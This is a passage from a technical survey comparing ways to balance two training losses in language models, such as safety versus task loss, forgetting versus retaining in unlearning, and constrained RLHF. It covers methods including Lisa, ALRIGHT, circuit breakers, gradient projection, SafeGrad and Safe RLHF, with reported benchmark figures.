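| Task accuracy | 95.4 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 95.9 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 94.5 |

A stronger penalty reduced harmful answers by up to 13 points and cost about one point of accuracy.

The penalty seems to protect the model more than alternation does. Huang and colleagues tested the two separately and together, averaging the results over five shares of harmful data from 0% to 30%. Alternation alone gave a harmful score of 46.1 and an accuracy of 95.2. The penalty alone gave 32.5 and 87.0, and the combination gave 39.6 and 94.8. They explain that without safety blocks, the penalty keeps the model near its starting point, so it stays safe but learns the customer's task less well. This fits Guo and colleagues' results with LoRA.

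Mixing safety data into the customer's data, which amounts to joint updating, gave an average harmful score of 43.3 and an accuracy of 95.3. This is slightly better than alternating in long blocks without the penalty, as the block-length example would suggest. But mixing did worse than plain alternation when the customer's data consisted of GSM8K math problems. Averaged over three models, the harmful score was 48.1 for mixing, 46.5 for plain alternation and 36.2 for Lisa.

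Lisa's effect on accuracy was also less predictable on the math problems. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary fine-tuning for Llama-2-7B (17.9% versus 22.1%) and a smaller OPT model (2.4% versus 6.6%), but higher for Mistral-7B (28.0% versus 24.3%). Each training step took about 8% longer.

### Supervised and preference training in sequence

Developers often train a chat model first on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The second stage typically uses DPO, the method from which NPO derives. The two stages form an alternation schedule with one very long block for each loss, so in the one-weight example the weight ends at the second loss's minimum.

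Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove that the same can happen with these two losses. They measure how far a model is above the minimum of

```
λ · L_DPO + (1 − λ) · L_supervised
```

for a chosen λ between 0 and 1. They show that some datasets exist for which sequential training leaves a gap that does not shrink, whatever λ is and however long both stages last. During the second stage nothing holds the first loss down, and extra steps only bring the model closer to the second loss's minimum. DPO does penalize movement away from a reference model. But Fernando and colleagues argue that this cannot prevent forgetting, because the penalty applies to prompts from the preference data and not to the earlier training examples.

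The proof treats the model as a softmax over fixed features, as if only its last layer were trained. It also relies on specially constructed data, so it does not show that every sequential run has such a gap.

Their first alternative, ALRIGHT, chooses a loss at random before every step:

```
repeat:
    with probability λ:   θ = θ − α_t · ∇L_DPO(θ)
    otherwise:            θ = θ − α_t · ∇L_supervised(θ)
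```

Here α_t is the learning rate at step t, and each gradient is computed on a random batch. The average update follows the gradient of the weighted sum, and Fernando and colleagues prove that the method converges to the trade-off set by λ. Because λ controls how many steps each loss gets rather than the size of its gradient, it would still work if each loss had its own Adam state. An ordinary loss weight would cancel out in that case.

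Choosing the objective at random at each step adds noise. In the one-weight example with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the root-mean-square distance from the midpoint is 0.23, compared with 0.05 for strict alternation. Decaying the learning rate reduces this noise too.

The second method, MAXRIGHT, replaces the fixed probability with an adaptive choice between the two losses. With Llama-3-8B, the two methods scored up to 3% higher than sequential training on MMLU, and their win rate on the preference data, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo, was up to 31% higher.

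Joint updating also balanced the two losses better than sequential training did, so the main advantage of ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT over joint updating is that they use less memory and computation per update. Fernando and colleagues say that joint updating needs much more memory because the software has to keep the intermediate results of both losses at once. A developer can avoid most of this extra memory use by computing one gradient after the other and adding them before the update, but each update still takes two batches of computation.

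### Loss weights that change during training

A developer can also use both losses at every step and gradually change their weights. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, do this to stop a model from producing harmful text. One loss, L_s, is the cosine similarity between the model's activations on harmful text and those of the original model, with negative values set to zero. The other, L_r, is the distance between the two models' activations on ordinary text. At step t of T, the total loss is

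```
L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r

c_s = α (1 − t/(2T))
c_r = α t/(2T)
```

They used α = 5 for Mistral-7B and α = 10 for Llama-3-8B, with 150 steps in both cases. For Llama, the weights change as follows:

| Step | 0 | 75 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on changing harmful activations, c_s | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Weight on keeping ordinary activations, c_r | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

The two weights always add up to α, and the retain weight is never the larger of the two. Zou and colleagues chose the schedule to balance the two aims. A small retain weight probably does little harm early on, because the model starts as an exact copy of the original and has no damage to repair. Once the activations on harmful text are perpendicular to the original ones, L_s and its gradient are zero, so the later steps can mostly repair ordinary behavior. This resembles SCRUB's closing phase, but the shift is gradual.

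In the one-weight example, the same schedule moves the minimum of the weighted sum steadily from 1 to 0. With α = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and 150 steps, the weight trails the minimum by about 0.06 and ends close to the midpoint. The early imbalance has almost no effect on the final result when both losses are bowl-shaped, but in a neural network it could lead training to a different solution.

Averaged over a range of attacks, the method cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama. Scores on a conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%, while refusals of harmless real-world requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. However, Zou and colleagues' ablations varied the data and the form of L_s but did not vary the schedule. A suitable control would hold the weights constant at their averages,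 which are 7.5 and 2.5 for Llama.

If the optimizer is Adam with β₂ = 0.999, a schedule this short is also affected by the lag that Liu and colleagues describe. At step 150, the first step's squared gradient still has 86% as much weight in the running average as the last step's.

Another option is to set the loss weights from the gradients during training. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) balances the forget and retain losses by the size of their gradients with respect to the logits. Without balancing, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not forget facts about the Challenger disaster at the default learning rate. Raising the rate to 4 × 10⁻⁵ made it forget them, but the model then kept less of its other knowledge and relearned the forgotten facts more easily. A higher shared rate scales up the updates from both losses, so it cannot correct an imbalance between them.

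### Learning rates for forgetting and retaining

Most published sweeps vary one learning rate that both losses share. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tried eight rates for each unlearning method. With gradient difference, the retain loss started at 4.94 and the forget loss at 3.47:

| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final retain loss | 5.03 | 4.99 | 5.01 | 5.06 |
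| Final forget loss | 30.6 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.7 |

A sevenfold change in the learning rate hardly affected the retain loss, whereas Choi and colleagues found only a narrow range of usable rates for the same kind of loss on TOFU. The forget loss was far above the level of random guessing at every rate, so all of these runs forgot much more than necessary. A sweep like this cannot show whether lowering the rate for forgetting alone would have been better.

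Sarmasarkar and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to varying the two rates separately. They trained a small network to predict characters in Shakespeare's plays, then made it unlearn about a tenth of the text. They multiplied each forget gradient by λ. With SGD, this makes the forget learning rate λ times the retain rate. They also changed how many of the eight unlearning passes included forget steps. The table gives the minimum ε for one retain step per forget step:

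| Ratio of forget to retain rate, λ | 4 passes with forget steps | 7 passes with forget steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.2 | 10.4 |
| 1.5 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

Tripling the forget rate or extending the forget phase helped only a little, but doing both made the attack fail almost completely. Increasing the retain steps per forget step from 1 to 9, at the lower rate and with four passes, raised the minimum only from 13.2 to 14.4. Accuracy barely differed between most of these settings, so stronger forgetting did not visibly reduce the network's ability to predict the rest of the text.

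The learning rate can also change over time for both losses together. SCRUB lowers it to calm the oscillation, while *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) raises it along a reversed cosine curve. The full curve takes 200 passes, but the reported runs stop after at most 50, to keep the early increase slow. On the usual form of this curve, the rate has risen only 15% of the way from its minimum to its maximum by pass 50. The researchers also searched for the best number of passes for each of the 30 people or things to be forgotten. Because the rate keeps rising, stopping late means more steps and larger ones, so the stopping time matters more than it does under SCRUB's falling rate.

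## Gradient projection tested against tuned fixed weights

When the forget and retain gradients conflict, gradient projection removes the conflicting part of one or both before adding them. Yu and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, under the name PCGrad, for networks that learn several tasks at once. Many unlearning methods project only the forget gradient:

```
if g_f · g_r < 0:
    g̃_f = g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r
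else:
    g̃_f = g_f
θ = θ − η (g̃_f + g_r)
```

When the two gradients conflict, projection makes g̃_f perpendicular to g_r, so a small step along their sum lowers the retain loss by as much as a step along g_r alone. In the earlier example with g_f = (30, 10) and g_r = (−1, 2), projection turns g_f into (28, 14) and the sum into (27, 16). The inner product of the sum with g_r is then 5, compared with −5 without projection.

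### Projection as a changing loss weight

Substituting the formula for g̃_f and collecting terms gives, for conflicting gradients at an angle φ,

```
g̃_f + g_r = g_f + (1 + ‖g_f‖ |cos φ| / ‖g_r‖) g_r
```

The step after projection is the gradient of a weighted sum of the forget and retain losses, with a larger weight on the retain loss. In the example the retain weight is 3, since (30, 10) + 3 · (−1, 2) = (27, 16). If the forget gradient is ten times as long as the retain gradient and the cosine is −0.4, the retain weight becomes 5. A developer who had fixed the weight at 5 beforehand would have taken the same step. Projecting the whole gradient at once can therefore beat a well-chosen fixed weight only if changing the weight from step to step helps.

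The effect depends on which gradient the method projects. The table gives the resulting weights on g_f and g_r at a cosine of −0.4.

| Projected gradient | Forget gradient 10 times as long | Equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Forget only | 1 and 5 | 1 and 1.4 |
| Retain only | 1.04 and 1 | 1.4 and 1 |
| Both, as in PCGrad | 1.04 and 5 | 1.4 and 1.4 |

When the gradients have equal lengths, PCGrad only makes the plain sum 1.4 times as long, which amounts to a higher learning rate. When the forget gradient is much longer than the retain gradient, projecting the retain gradient changes almost nothing.

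Batch noise weakens projection. Suppose the true length ratio is 10 and the true cosine is −0.4, but the noise in the retain gradient is independent and has ten times the squared norm of the signal. The measured squared norm is then eleven times the true value, so projection gives the retain gradient a weight of only about 1 + 4/11 ≈ 1.4 instead of 5. In units of η‖g_r‖², where g_r is the true retain gradient, the retain loss rises by about 2.6 per step, compared with 3 for the plain sum. A fixed weight of 5 would still lower it by 1.

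As with the plain sum, Adam can undo the protection. For g_f = (4, 7) and g_r = (2, −3), projection gives a combined gradient of (8, 1). Adam rescales this to (1, 1) in steady state, and the resulting step raises the retain loss.

Some methods project each module's gradient separately, which gives each module its own retain weight. A single loss weight cannot reproduce this. In the extreme case, projection is applied to each parameter separately. It then drops the forget gradient wherever its sign differs from that of the retain gradient, and adds the two gradients wherever their signs agree.

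### What the audits found

Xin and colleagues tested whether changing the weights during training helps. They trained translation models from English into French and Chinese with PCGrad and four other special optimizers. All runs used the same batch size and number of steps, and the learning rate was tuned for each optimizer. For comparison, they varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which is equivalent to varying fixed loss weights.

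Every special optimizer produced results on the same trade-off curve as the fixed weights. Xin and colleagues also tracked the weights that PCGrad and three of the others applied during training. In most runs these weights barely changed, so the methods behaved much like fixed weights.

When Romanian replaced Chinese, there were only about 610,000 Romanian examples, against 41 million for French. Sampling the two languages at fixed rates of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both. The special optimizers settled near equal weights and generalized significantly worse.

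Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A network four times as deep, trained with fixed weights, ran at about the same speed as the small network with a special optimizer and improved the whole trade-off curve.

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, object that two similar tasks are too easy a test. Under certain conditions, such as equal gradient lengths, most specialized optimizers converge to equal weights. They found a similar pattern in experiments on pairs of overlapping handwritten digits. When a network classified both digits or reconstructed both, nearly all the optimizers gave each task a weight close to 0.5 and did about as well as a plain sum of the losses.

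The results changed when the network had to classify one digit and reconstruct the other, tasks whose gradients differ in length. Gama and Grassi searched seven learning rates and six dropout rates for each method, and most special optimizers clearly beat equal weights. PCGrad was not among the eight they chose for further tests.

IMTL, a specialized multi-task optimizer, had no clear advantage over equal task weights when a network learned two tasks on street scenes. An advantage appeared with a third task and grew when the number of object classes rose from 7 to 19. The task gradients were also less aligned with their average in this harder version than in the original.

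However, Gama and Grassi also conclude that unequal fixed weights can compete with the special optimizers. They object that searching for good weights takes too much compute when there are many tasks. Unlearning usually has just two losses, so the search covers only one number, their relative weight.

### SAGO and its baseline

Forgetting and retaining differ more than two translation tasks do, so projection might help more in unlearning. Xiao and colleagues report large gains. They trained Zephyr-7B to forget WMDP's biology texts, using three forget losses, and compared summing the forget and retain gradients, projecting them module by module, and SAGO, which chooses between them for each weight. The table gives MMLU scores. The model scored 59.8 before unlearning.

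| Forget loss | Plain sum | Projection by module | SAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| NPO | 38.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| SimNPO | 26.7 | 56.4 | 57.4 |

Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.4% to between 24.5% and 32.9% in all nine runs. Guessing would score about 25% on either test, so two of the plain-sum runs had ruined the model, and their low WMDP scores are not evidence of selective forgetting.

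With gradient ascent, projecting the whole gradient at once raised MMLU from 25.1 to 51.0. Projecting by module added 2.0 points and SAGO another 1.1. Whole-gradient projection, which produced about 89% of the total gain, is equivalent to varying the retain weight at each step, so a larger fixed weight might have produced much of the same gain.

Xiao and colleagues did not systematically test gradient projection against tuned fixed weights. They first matched the methods on forgetting and then compared what each model retained. Both loss weights defaulted to 1, and they swept either one between 0.1 and 1 only when a method needed it to match the baseline's forgetting. This rule does not call for a sweep if training on a plain sum of the losses already makes the model forget everything it was meant to forget, even if it also destroys the model's general knowledge.

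The range allowed for the fixed weights was probably wide enough to include the weighting that projection produced. Lowering the forget weight to 0.1 makes the retain weight ten times as large relative to it. For gradient ascent on the cybersecurity texts, the reported average cosines imply that projection raised the retain weight to only about 2, if we treat the averages as a single step. A direct control would be to record the weight that projection applies at each step, then repeat the run with the average as a fixed weight.

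SAGO has one advantage over any loss weight in that no entry of its update points against the measured retain gradient, and Adam's division by √v̂ preserves signs. Momentum can still carry over signs from earlier steps, but in steady state Adam could not undo SAGO's protection the way it undid projection's in the example.

The high average cosine between SAGO's update and the retain gradient, 0.57, is weaker evidence because SAGO chooses each entry of the update to agree with the current batch's retain gradient, including its noise. Even if the forget and retain gradients were independent Gaussian noise, the cosine would be between 0.45 and 0.84, depending on their relative lengths.

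Working weight by weight helped more when Xiao and colleagues made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 50 real people. The scores below measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones, for those people and for related facts it should have kept.

| Forget loss and method | To forget | To keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| NPO, plain sum | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| NPO, projection by module | 3.0 | 28.4 |
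| NPO, SAGO | 5.4 | 41.7 |
| SimNPO, plain sum | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| SimNPO, projection by module | 13.3 | 53.5 |
| SimNPO, SAGO | 12.9 | 56.9 |

With NPO, SAGO did better than the plain sum on both forgetting and retention. It retained much more than projection did but forgot slightly less. With SimNPO, SAGO and projection both retained more than the plain sum but forgot less, so their advantage in retention may partly reflect a different position on the same trade-off curve.

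Xiao and colleagues also tested GRU, a 2025 unlearning method that projects the whole gradient. With NPO on the biology texts, GRU scored 26.2% on WMDP and 42.1% on MMLU, compared with 32.9% and 55.4% for projection by module. GRU removed more of the targeted knowledge but also lost more general knowledge, so neither method did better on both benchmarks.

### Putting forgetting first

Reisizadeh and colleagues make the opposite choice in BLUR and protect the forget loss. They argue that when the law or safety requires removal, a model should keep only what is compatible with complete forgetting. Among all models that minimize the forget loss, they look for the one with the lowest retain loss. The update is

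```
u = γ g_f + g_r − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_f‖²) g_f
```

A small step against u lowers the forget loss at a rate of γ‖g_f‖², whatever the retain gradient is. Unlike PCGrad, BLUR removes the retain gradient's component along the forget gradient even when the two gradients agree. The update is again a weighted sum of the two gradients. When the forget gradient is 10 times as long as the retain gradient and their cosine is −0.4, the forget weight is γ + 0.04, so BLUR differs little from a fixed weight γ. The adjustment becomes important when the forget gradient is short, as it is late in training with NPO.

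To show that no fixed weight can express this priority, Reisizadeh and colleagues use a model with one weight θ. The forget loss is |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|, which is lowest anywhere between −1 and 1, and the retain loss is (θ − 2)². The best value is therefore 1. But minimizing

```
(θ − 2)² + λ (|θ − 1| + |θ + 1|)
```

gives exactly θ = 1 for every λ of at least 1. The example shows that a small weight fails, but any sufficiently large fixed weight solves the problem.

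With NPO, the formal problem has no solution, because the loss approaches its minimum only as the probability of the forget answers goes to zero. The convergence theorem shows only that the average squared forget gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, given a suitable learning rate and bounded losses and gradients. It doesn't cover gradient ascent, because that loss is unbounded.

BLUR's cleanest comparison uses the activation-based losses of RMU, a method introduced with the WMDP benchmark. Zephyr-7B trained on the plain sum of these losses scored 31.2% on the biology questions, 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions and 57.1 on MMLU. With BLUR and the same losses, it scored 26.9%, 26.6% and 57.0. BLUR therefore produced more forgetting with almost no further drop in MMLU, though a larger forget weight in the plain sum might have done the same.

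On MUSE's news articles, BLUR with NPO lowered the knowledge score to 29.0 on the articles to be forgotten and kept it at 46.7 on the rest, while NPO with a plain sum scored 43.9 and 37.5, respectively. In the main trade-off plot, Reisizadeh and colleagues vary the loss weight for gradient difference but not for NPO. Huang, Wang and colleagues use a method without projection, which memorizes the forget data and then moves the weights the opposite way. At α = 1, it scored 29.4 on the articles to be forgotten and 55.6 on the rest. Both papers give the same scores for the original and retrained models, so their results can reasonably be compared, and they favor the method without projection.

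Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, also put forgetting first, but they penalize gradient similarity instead of projecting. With ℓ_f as the ordinary, unflipped loss on the forget data, they define

```
Φ(θ) = ℓ_f(θ) − β cos(∇ℓ_f, ∇L_r)

repeat:
    5 to 10 steps of ascent on Φ
    one step of descent on L_r + ρ ‖∇Φ‖²
```

The ascent steps raise the forget loss and move the weights toward values where forgetting interferes less with retaining. The last term penalizes moving away from points where Φ is flat, and ρ grows during training. Differentiating this term takes a lot of computation because Φ already contains gradients.

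OFMU's theory has a gap. A flat point of Φ can be a minimum, where the model still remembers the forget data, and only the ascent steps favor a maximum. The convergence result for those steps assumes that Φ is convex and has a maximum. But a convex function over all possible weights has a maximum only if it is constant, so the result covers no useful case.

In the experiments, OFMU preserved more utility than NPO at similar forget quality. When Llama-2-7B forgot 20 TOFU authors, both methods had a forget quality of 0.42, but utility was 0.61 with OFMU and 0.54 with NPO.

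### The same baselines in different papers

BLUR and OFMU start from the same public version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, fine-tuned on TOFU, so comparing their results helps check how carefully researchers tune their baselines. The table gives forget quality and utility from each paper's own comparison.

| Method | Comparison in | Forget quality, 10 authors | Utility, 10 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Utility, 20 authors |
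|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | BLUR paper | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| NPO | OFMU paper | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| SimNPO | BLUR paper | 0.068 | 0.57 | 0.005 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | OFMU paper | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.58 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰³ | 0.54 |
| BLUR | BLUR paper | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| OFMU | OFMU paper | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

SimNPO's forget quality for ten authors is above the usual passing threshold of 0.05 in one paper and 98 orders of magnitude below it in the other. OFMU's forget quality for ten authors, 0.15, is lower than the 0.40 that Reisizadeh and colleagues got from NPO, although OFMU kept more utility. Tuning or setup can evidently affect results more than the choice of method does.

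Results for the special methods also vary between papers. MMLU fell by 1.1 points when Reisizadeh and colleagues ran BLUR with RMU's losses on WMDP, but by 6.3 when Xiao and colleagues ran the same combination on the biology texts. Xiao and colleagues' best SAGO run lost 2.4 points, which looks better than their own BLUR result but worse than Reisizadeh and colleagues'.

### Projection in safety fine-tuning

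In SafeGrad, Yi and colleagues project the gradient from a customer's fine-tuning data against a safety gradient, then add the safety gradient with a weight ρ, which is 1 by default. Their safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model's answers to harmful prompts, so the model learns to match whole probability distributions instead of a single refusal.

The table gives results for Gemma-3-4B-IT on the movie-review data used for the cosine measurements, with a harmful share of 20% and 100 safety examples.

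| Method | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.1 | 94.4 |
| Lisa | 43.3 | 93.9 |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 32.7 | 93.8 |
| SafeGrad, ordinary loss on refusals | 11.7 | 93.7 |
| SafeGrad, KL loss | 4.4 | 93.5 |

SafeGrad differs from mixing in the weight of the safety loss as well as in projection. Mixing 100 safety examples with 1,000 customer examples gives the safety loss about a tenth of the weight of the customer's loss. SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at every step and gives both losses a weight of 1, so the safety loss has about ten times the relative weight it has under mixing.

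Projection itself may have added little. With 25% harmful data, the cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient averaged only −0.05. At that cosine, projection would have raised the safety weight from 1 to just 1.5 even if the customer's gradient had been ten times as long as the safety gradient.

The test of ρ, the weight on the safety gradient, comes close to the missing control. Yi and colleagues varied ρ from 0.5 to 100 with a harmful share of 10%. The harmful score stayed between 3.4 and 4.4, while task accuracy fell from 93.9 to 92.8. Projection only increases the safety gradient's weight beyond ρ, so at ρ = 100 the method is almost a plain weighted sum, unless the customer's gradient is hundreds of times as long as the safety gradient. A large fixed weight therefore seems to protect the model about as well as projection with a smaller ρ, but lowers accuracy by roughly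 one point. Yi and colleagues' main experiments do not include smaller fixed weights without projection.

SafeGrad's harmful score depended heavily on the choice of safety loss. With just ten safety examples, it was 31.5 with the ordinary loss and 4.6 with the KL loss. The KL version used nearly twice as many GB-hours of GPU memory (27.7 against 14.4) because it also has to run the original model.

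### A strong result that the formula does not explain

Gao and colleagues directly compared projection with a plain sum. When the safety and task gradients conflict, their method, NeuronGuard, picks one at random and projects it against the other. The table gives results, averaged over ten random seeds, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the movie-review task under an attack that switches off safety neurons.

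| Update | Task accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Plain sum | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Both gradients projected | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| One gradient projected, chosen at random | 0.92 | 0.04 |

This result is hard to reconcile with the mathematics, although it looks like strong evidence for random projection. For any pair of conflicting gradients, the average of the two possible random updates lies exactly halfway between the plain sum and the update with both gradients projected. It would be surprising if random projection worked so well when the other two methods fail.

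The randomness might help, or the optimizer might treat the three updates differently. The plain-sum run may also have had unsuitable settings. It was much worse at the task than ordinary fine-tuning and only slightly safer, so a simple trade-off between the two aims does not explain the result. Gao and colleagues varied the safety weight, over 0.5, 1 and 2, only with projection. A sweep of loss weights and learning rates for the plain sum would show whether it can train properly.

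Random projection also does not guarantee that both losses fall. With the gradients (30, 10) and (−1, 2), projecting the shorter one gives a total of (29.3, 12.1), whose inner product with the shorter gradient is −5.1, slightly worse than the plain sum's −5.

### A comparison across five weights

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, compare their method, RACO, with a plain weighted sum at five different weights. Each objective has its own DPO loss and its own labels for which answer is better. RACO starts from the weighted gradient and adds a correction:

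```
g₀ = w₁ g₁ + w₂ g₂
G  = min(p₁, w₁) g₁ + min(p₂, w₂) g₂
u  = g₀ + c ‖g₀‖ G / ‖G‖
```

The weights p₁ and p₂ come from an earlier method, CAGrad, which searches within a limited distance of g₀ for the direction that most improves whichever loss would improve least. Chen and colleagues found that, in language models, this correction can favor the less important objective too strongly, so RACO caps each weight at the value the user chose for that objective.

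RACO is not guaranteed to reach better end points than a weighted sum. For smooth losses and a small enough learning rate, any point that training approaches is a critical point of w₁L₁ + w₂L₂, where plain gradient descent on that sum would also stop. The two methods might still reach different critical points. The bound on the number of steps grows with c as 1/(1 − c²), so it is lowest at c = 0, the plain weighted sum. At c = 0.8, the bound is 2.8 times as high.

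Chen and colleagues also prove that capping the weights speeds up progress on the weighted sum. With two objectives, this happens because the cap moves the correction closer to g₀, which makes RACO more like the plain weighted sum.

RACO still did better in the experiments. One task was to write summaries that were both good and short, but in 60% of the 92,858 training pairs the better summary was the longer one. For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, RACO had a better trade-off curve between quality and conciseness than the weighted sum and another method. With 80% of the weight on quality, all three methods improved the quality of Llama's summaries, but only RACO also made them more concise.

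GPT-5.1 judged RACO's answers against those of the two baselines on a safety task whose objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness. With the two objectives weighted equally, RACO won 47% to 71% of the comparisons, depending on the baseline and the model being trained, so its advantage was inconsistent.

Comparing whole curves is a better test than comparing with a single plain sum, because a different loss weight cannot explain a gap between the curves. Step size might explain part of the gap. When G points the same way as g₀, RACO's update is 1 + c times as long as g₀, which under plain gradient descent amounts to a higher learning rate. Chen and colleagues tuned c for each model family, with values from 0.4 to 0.8. An equivalent search over the weighted sum's learning rate would rule out step size as an explanation.

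### Curvature and perpendicular steps

Projection protects a loss only to first order. At an exact optimum for safety, the safety gradient is zero, so there is nothing to project against. SafeGrad with the KL loss starts at such an optimum, because the model and its reference are initially identical.

Springer and colleagues argue that curvature bends training toward the sensitive directions. Their argument is strongest against methods that identify safe directions once, before training, whereas SafeGrad recomputes the safety gradient at every step. Suppose the safety loss is ½kx² and the task pushes x away from 0 with a force a. With learning rate η, the first step moves x by ηa and raises the safety loss by ½kη²a². From then on the gradients conflict, so projection removes the push, and the safety gradient pulls x back toward 0 if η is small enough. With exact gradients, the safety loss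 in this example stays at about the level reached after one step.

A fixed safety weight ρ also limits the damage. x settles at a/(ρk), where the two forces balance and the damage is a²/(2ρ²k). This is more damage than under projection with small steps, but it falls by a factor of 100 when ρ rises tenfold. Projection loses part of its advantage when batches are noisy, because it removes only the push along the measured safety gradient, which may differ greatly from the true one.

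## Experiments with a constraint in place of a fixed weight

A developer who sets the retain weight to 5 doesn't know how much knowledge the model will lose until training ends. With a constraint, the developer chooses the acceptable loss and training finds the weight. A chat model might become as helpful as possible while its average harm stays below a ceiling. An unlearning run might forget as much as possible while the retain loss stays below a ceiling ε:

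```
minimize L_f(θ)   subject to   L_r(θ) ≤ ε

Lagrangian:   L_f(θ) + λ (L_r(θ) − ε),   λ ≥ 0
```

Training updates the model's weights θ to reduce the Lagrangian. The constraint multiplier λ rises when the model violates the limit and falls when the model meets it. Because θ and λ each change in response to the other, training can oscillate.

### How the multiplier overshoots

Suppose a model has one weight θ and a loss of mθ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the constraint requires θ to be at least 1. The best allowed value is θ = 1, and λ has to equal m to hold the weight there. Let r be the multiplier's learning rate divided by the model's. With infinitely small steps, the two move according to

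```
dθ/dt = λ − mθ
dλ/dt = r (1 − θ)

eigenvalues:   ( −m ± √(m² − 4r) ) / 2
```

When r exceeds m²/4, the eigenvalues are complex and training oscillates. For m = 0.2 the threshold is 0.01, so avoiding oscillation requires the multiplier's learning rate to be at most a hundredth of the model's. The multiplier λ rises as long as θ is below 1. When θ reaches 1, λ is already above m, so θ overshoots, and λ starts to fall only once θ is above 1.

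At r = 1, the swings shrink by about half per cycle. Lowering r to 0.001 removes them, but the final approach takes about 20 times as long as at the threshold. At this lower r, a run that starts from θ = 0 also violates the limit throughout.

Alternating between updates to the model and the multiplier helps when steps have a finite size. With a learning rate of 0.1 for the model, simultaneous updates converge only if the multiplier's learning rate is below 0.2, while alternating updates converge at rates up to almost 40. The multiplier still oscillates before it converges.

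Adding a quadratic penalty, (ρ/2)(1 − θ)², also damps the swings and turns the Lagrangian into an augmented Lagrangian. The penalty raises the curvature from m to m + ρ, so ρ = 1.8 raises the threshold from 0.01 to 1. When the loss curves downward at the limit, no fixed weight gives the weighted loss a minimum there, but a penalty with a large enough ρ can create one.

### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes answers, a reward model trained on human comparisons scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a cost model that scores harm, and a constraint on its average:

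```
maximize E[reward]   subject to   E[cost] + d ≤ 0
```

Comparisons between answers determine only differences in cost, so they can't give a limit on the cost a fixed meaning. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the cost model on labels that mark each answer as harmful or harmless, which puts the boundary between the two at zero. Changing the parameter d makes the limit stricter or looser.

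When crowdworkers ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, they agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall ranking. Separating the objectives therefore made the data more consistent, as well as improving the training.

After three rounds of training, Alpaca-7B's share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. Each round used new preference data, and the second and third added prompts from deliberate attacks, so the multiplier is only one possible cause of these improvements.

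A more direct test compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The three highest and two lowest weights favored one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two aims better but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did in evaluations by GPT-4.

In theory, a single well-chosen weight should do equally well. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the best possible distribution of answers y to a prompt x for a fixed λ, given a reward r, a cost c and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model:

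```
π_λ(y | x)  ∝  π_original(y | x) · exp( (r(x, y) − λ c(x, y)) / β )
```

They prove that the expected cost under this distribution never rises as λ grows. If some distribution keeps the expected cost strictly below the limit, the constrained optimum corresponds to one value of λ, which a developer could find by bisection. Chittepu and colleagues estimate λ from sampled answers and then use r − λc to choose among new ones, without training the language model.

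Safe RLHF may have performed better because the seven fixed weights were too far apart, with none between 2 and 5, or because changing the weight during training produced a better optimization path. Repeating the run with λ fixed at its final value would help distinguish these explanations.

### What the theorems promise about the final model

In the game xy, the players circle the equilibrium, and their average position can be close to it even if they never reach it. Many theorems about multipliers guarantee only that the average is close to the equilibrium.

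Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, prove one for a method that needs no separate reward or cost model for its main training steps. They first train a model π_help with DPO on helpfulness comparisons. They then train π on pairs that contain a more harmful answer y_h and a safer answer y_s, with the loss

```
−log σ( (β/λ) [ log(π_help(y_h)/π(y_h)) − log(π_help(y_s)/π(y_s)) ] )
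```

The loss falls as π makes the safer answer more likely and the harmful one less likely, relative to π_help. With a larger λ, π has to move further from π_help to account for the same preference. After each round of training, people label new answers as safe or unsafe, and the estimated cost moves λ up or down.

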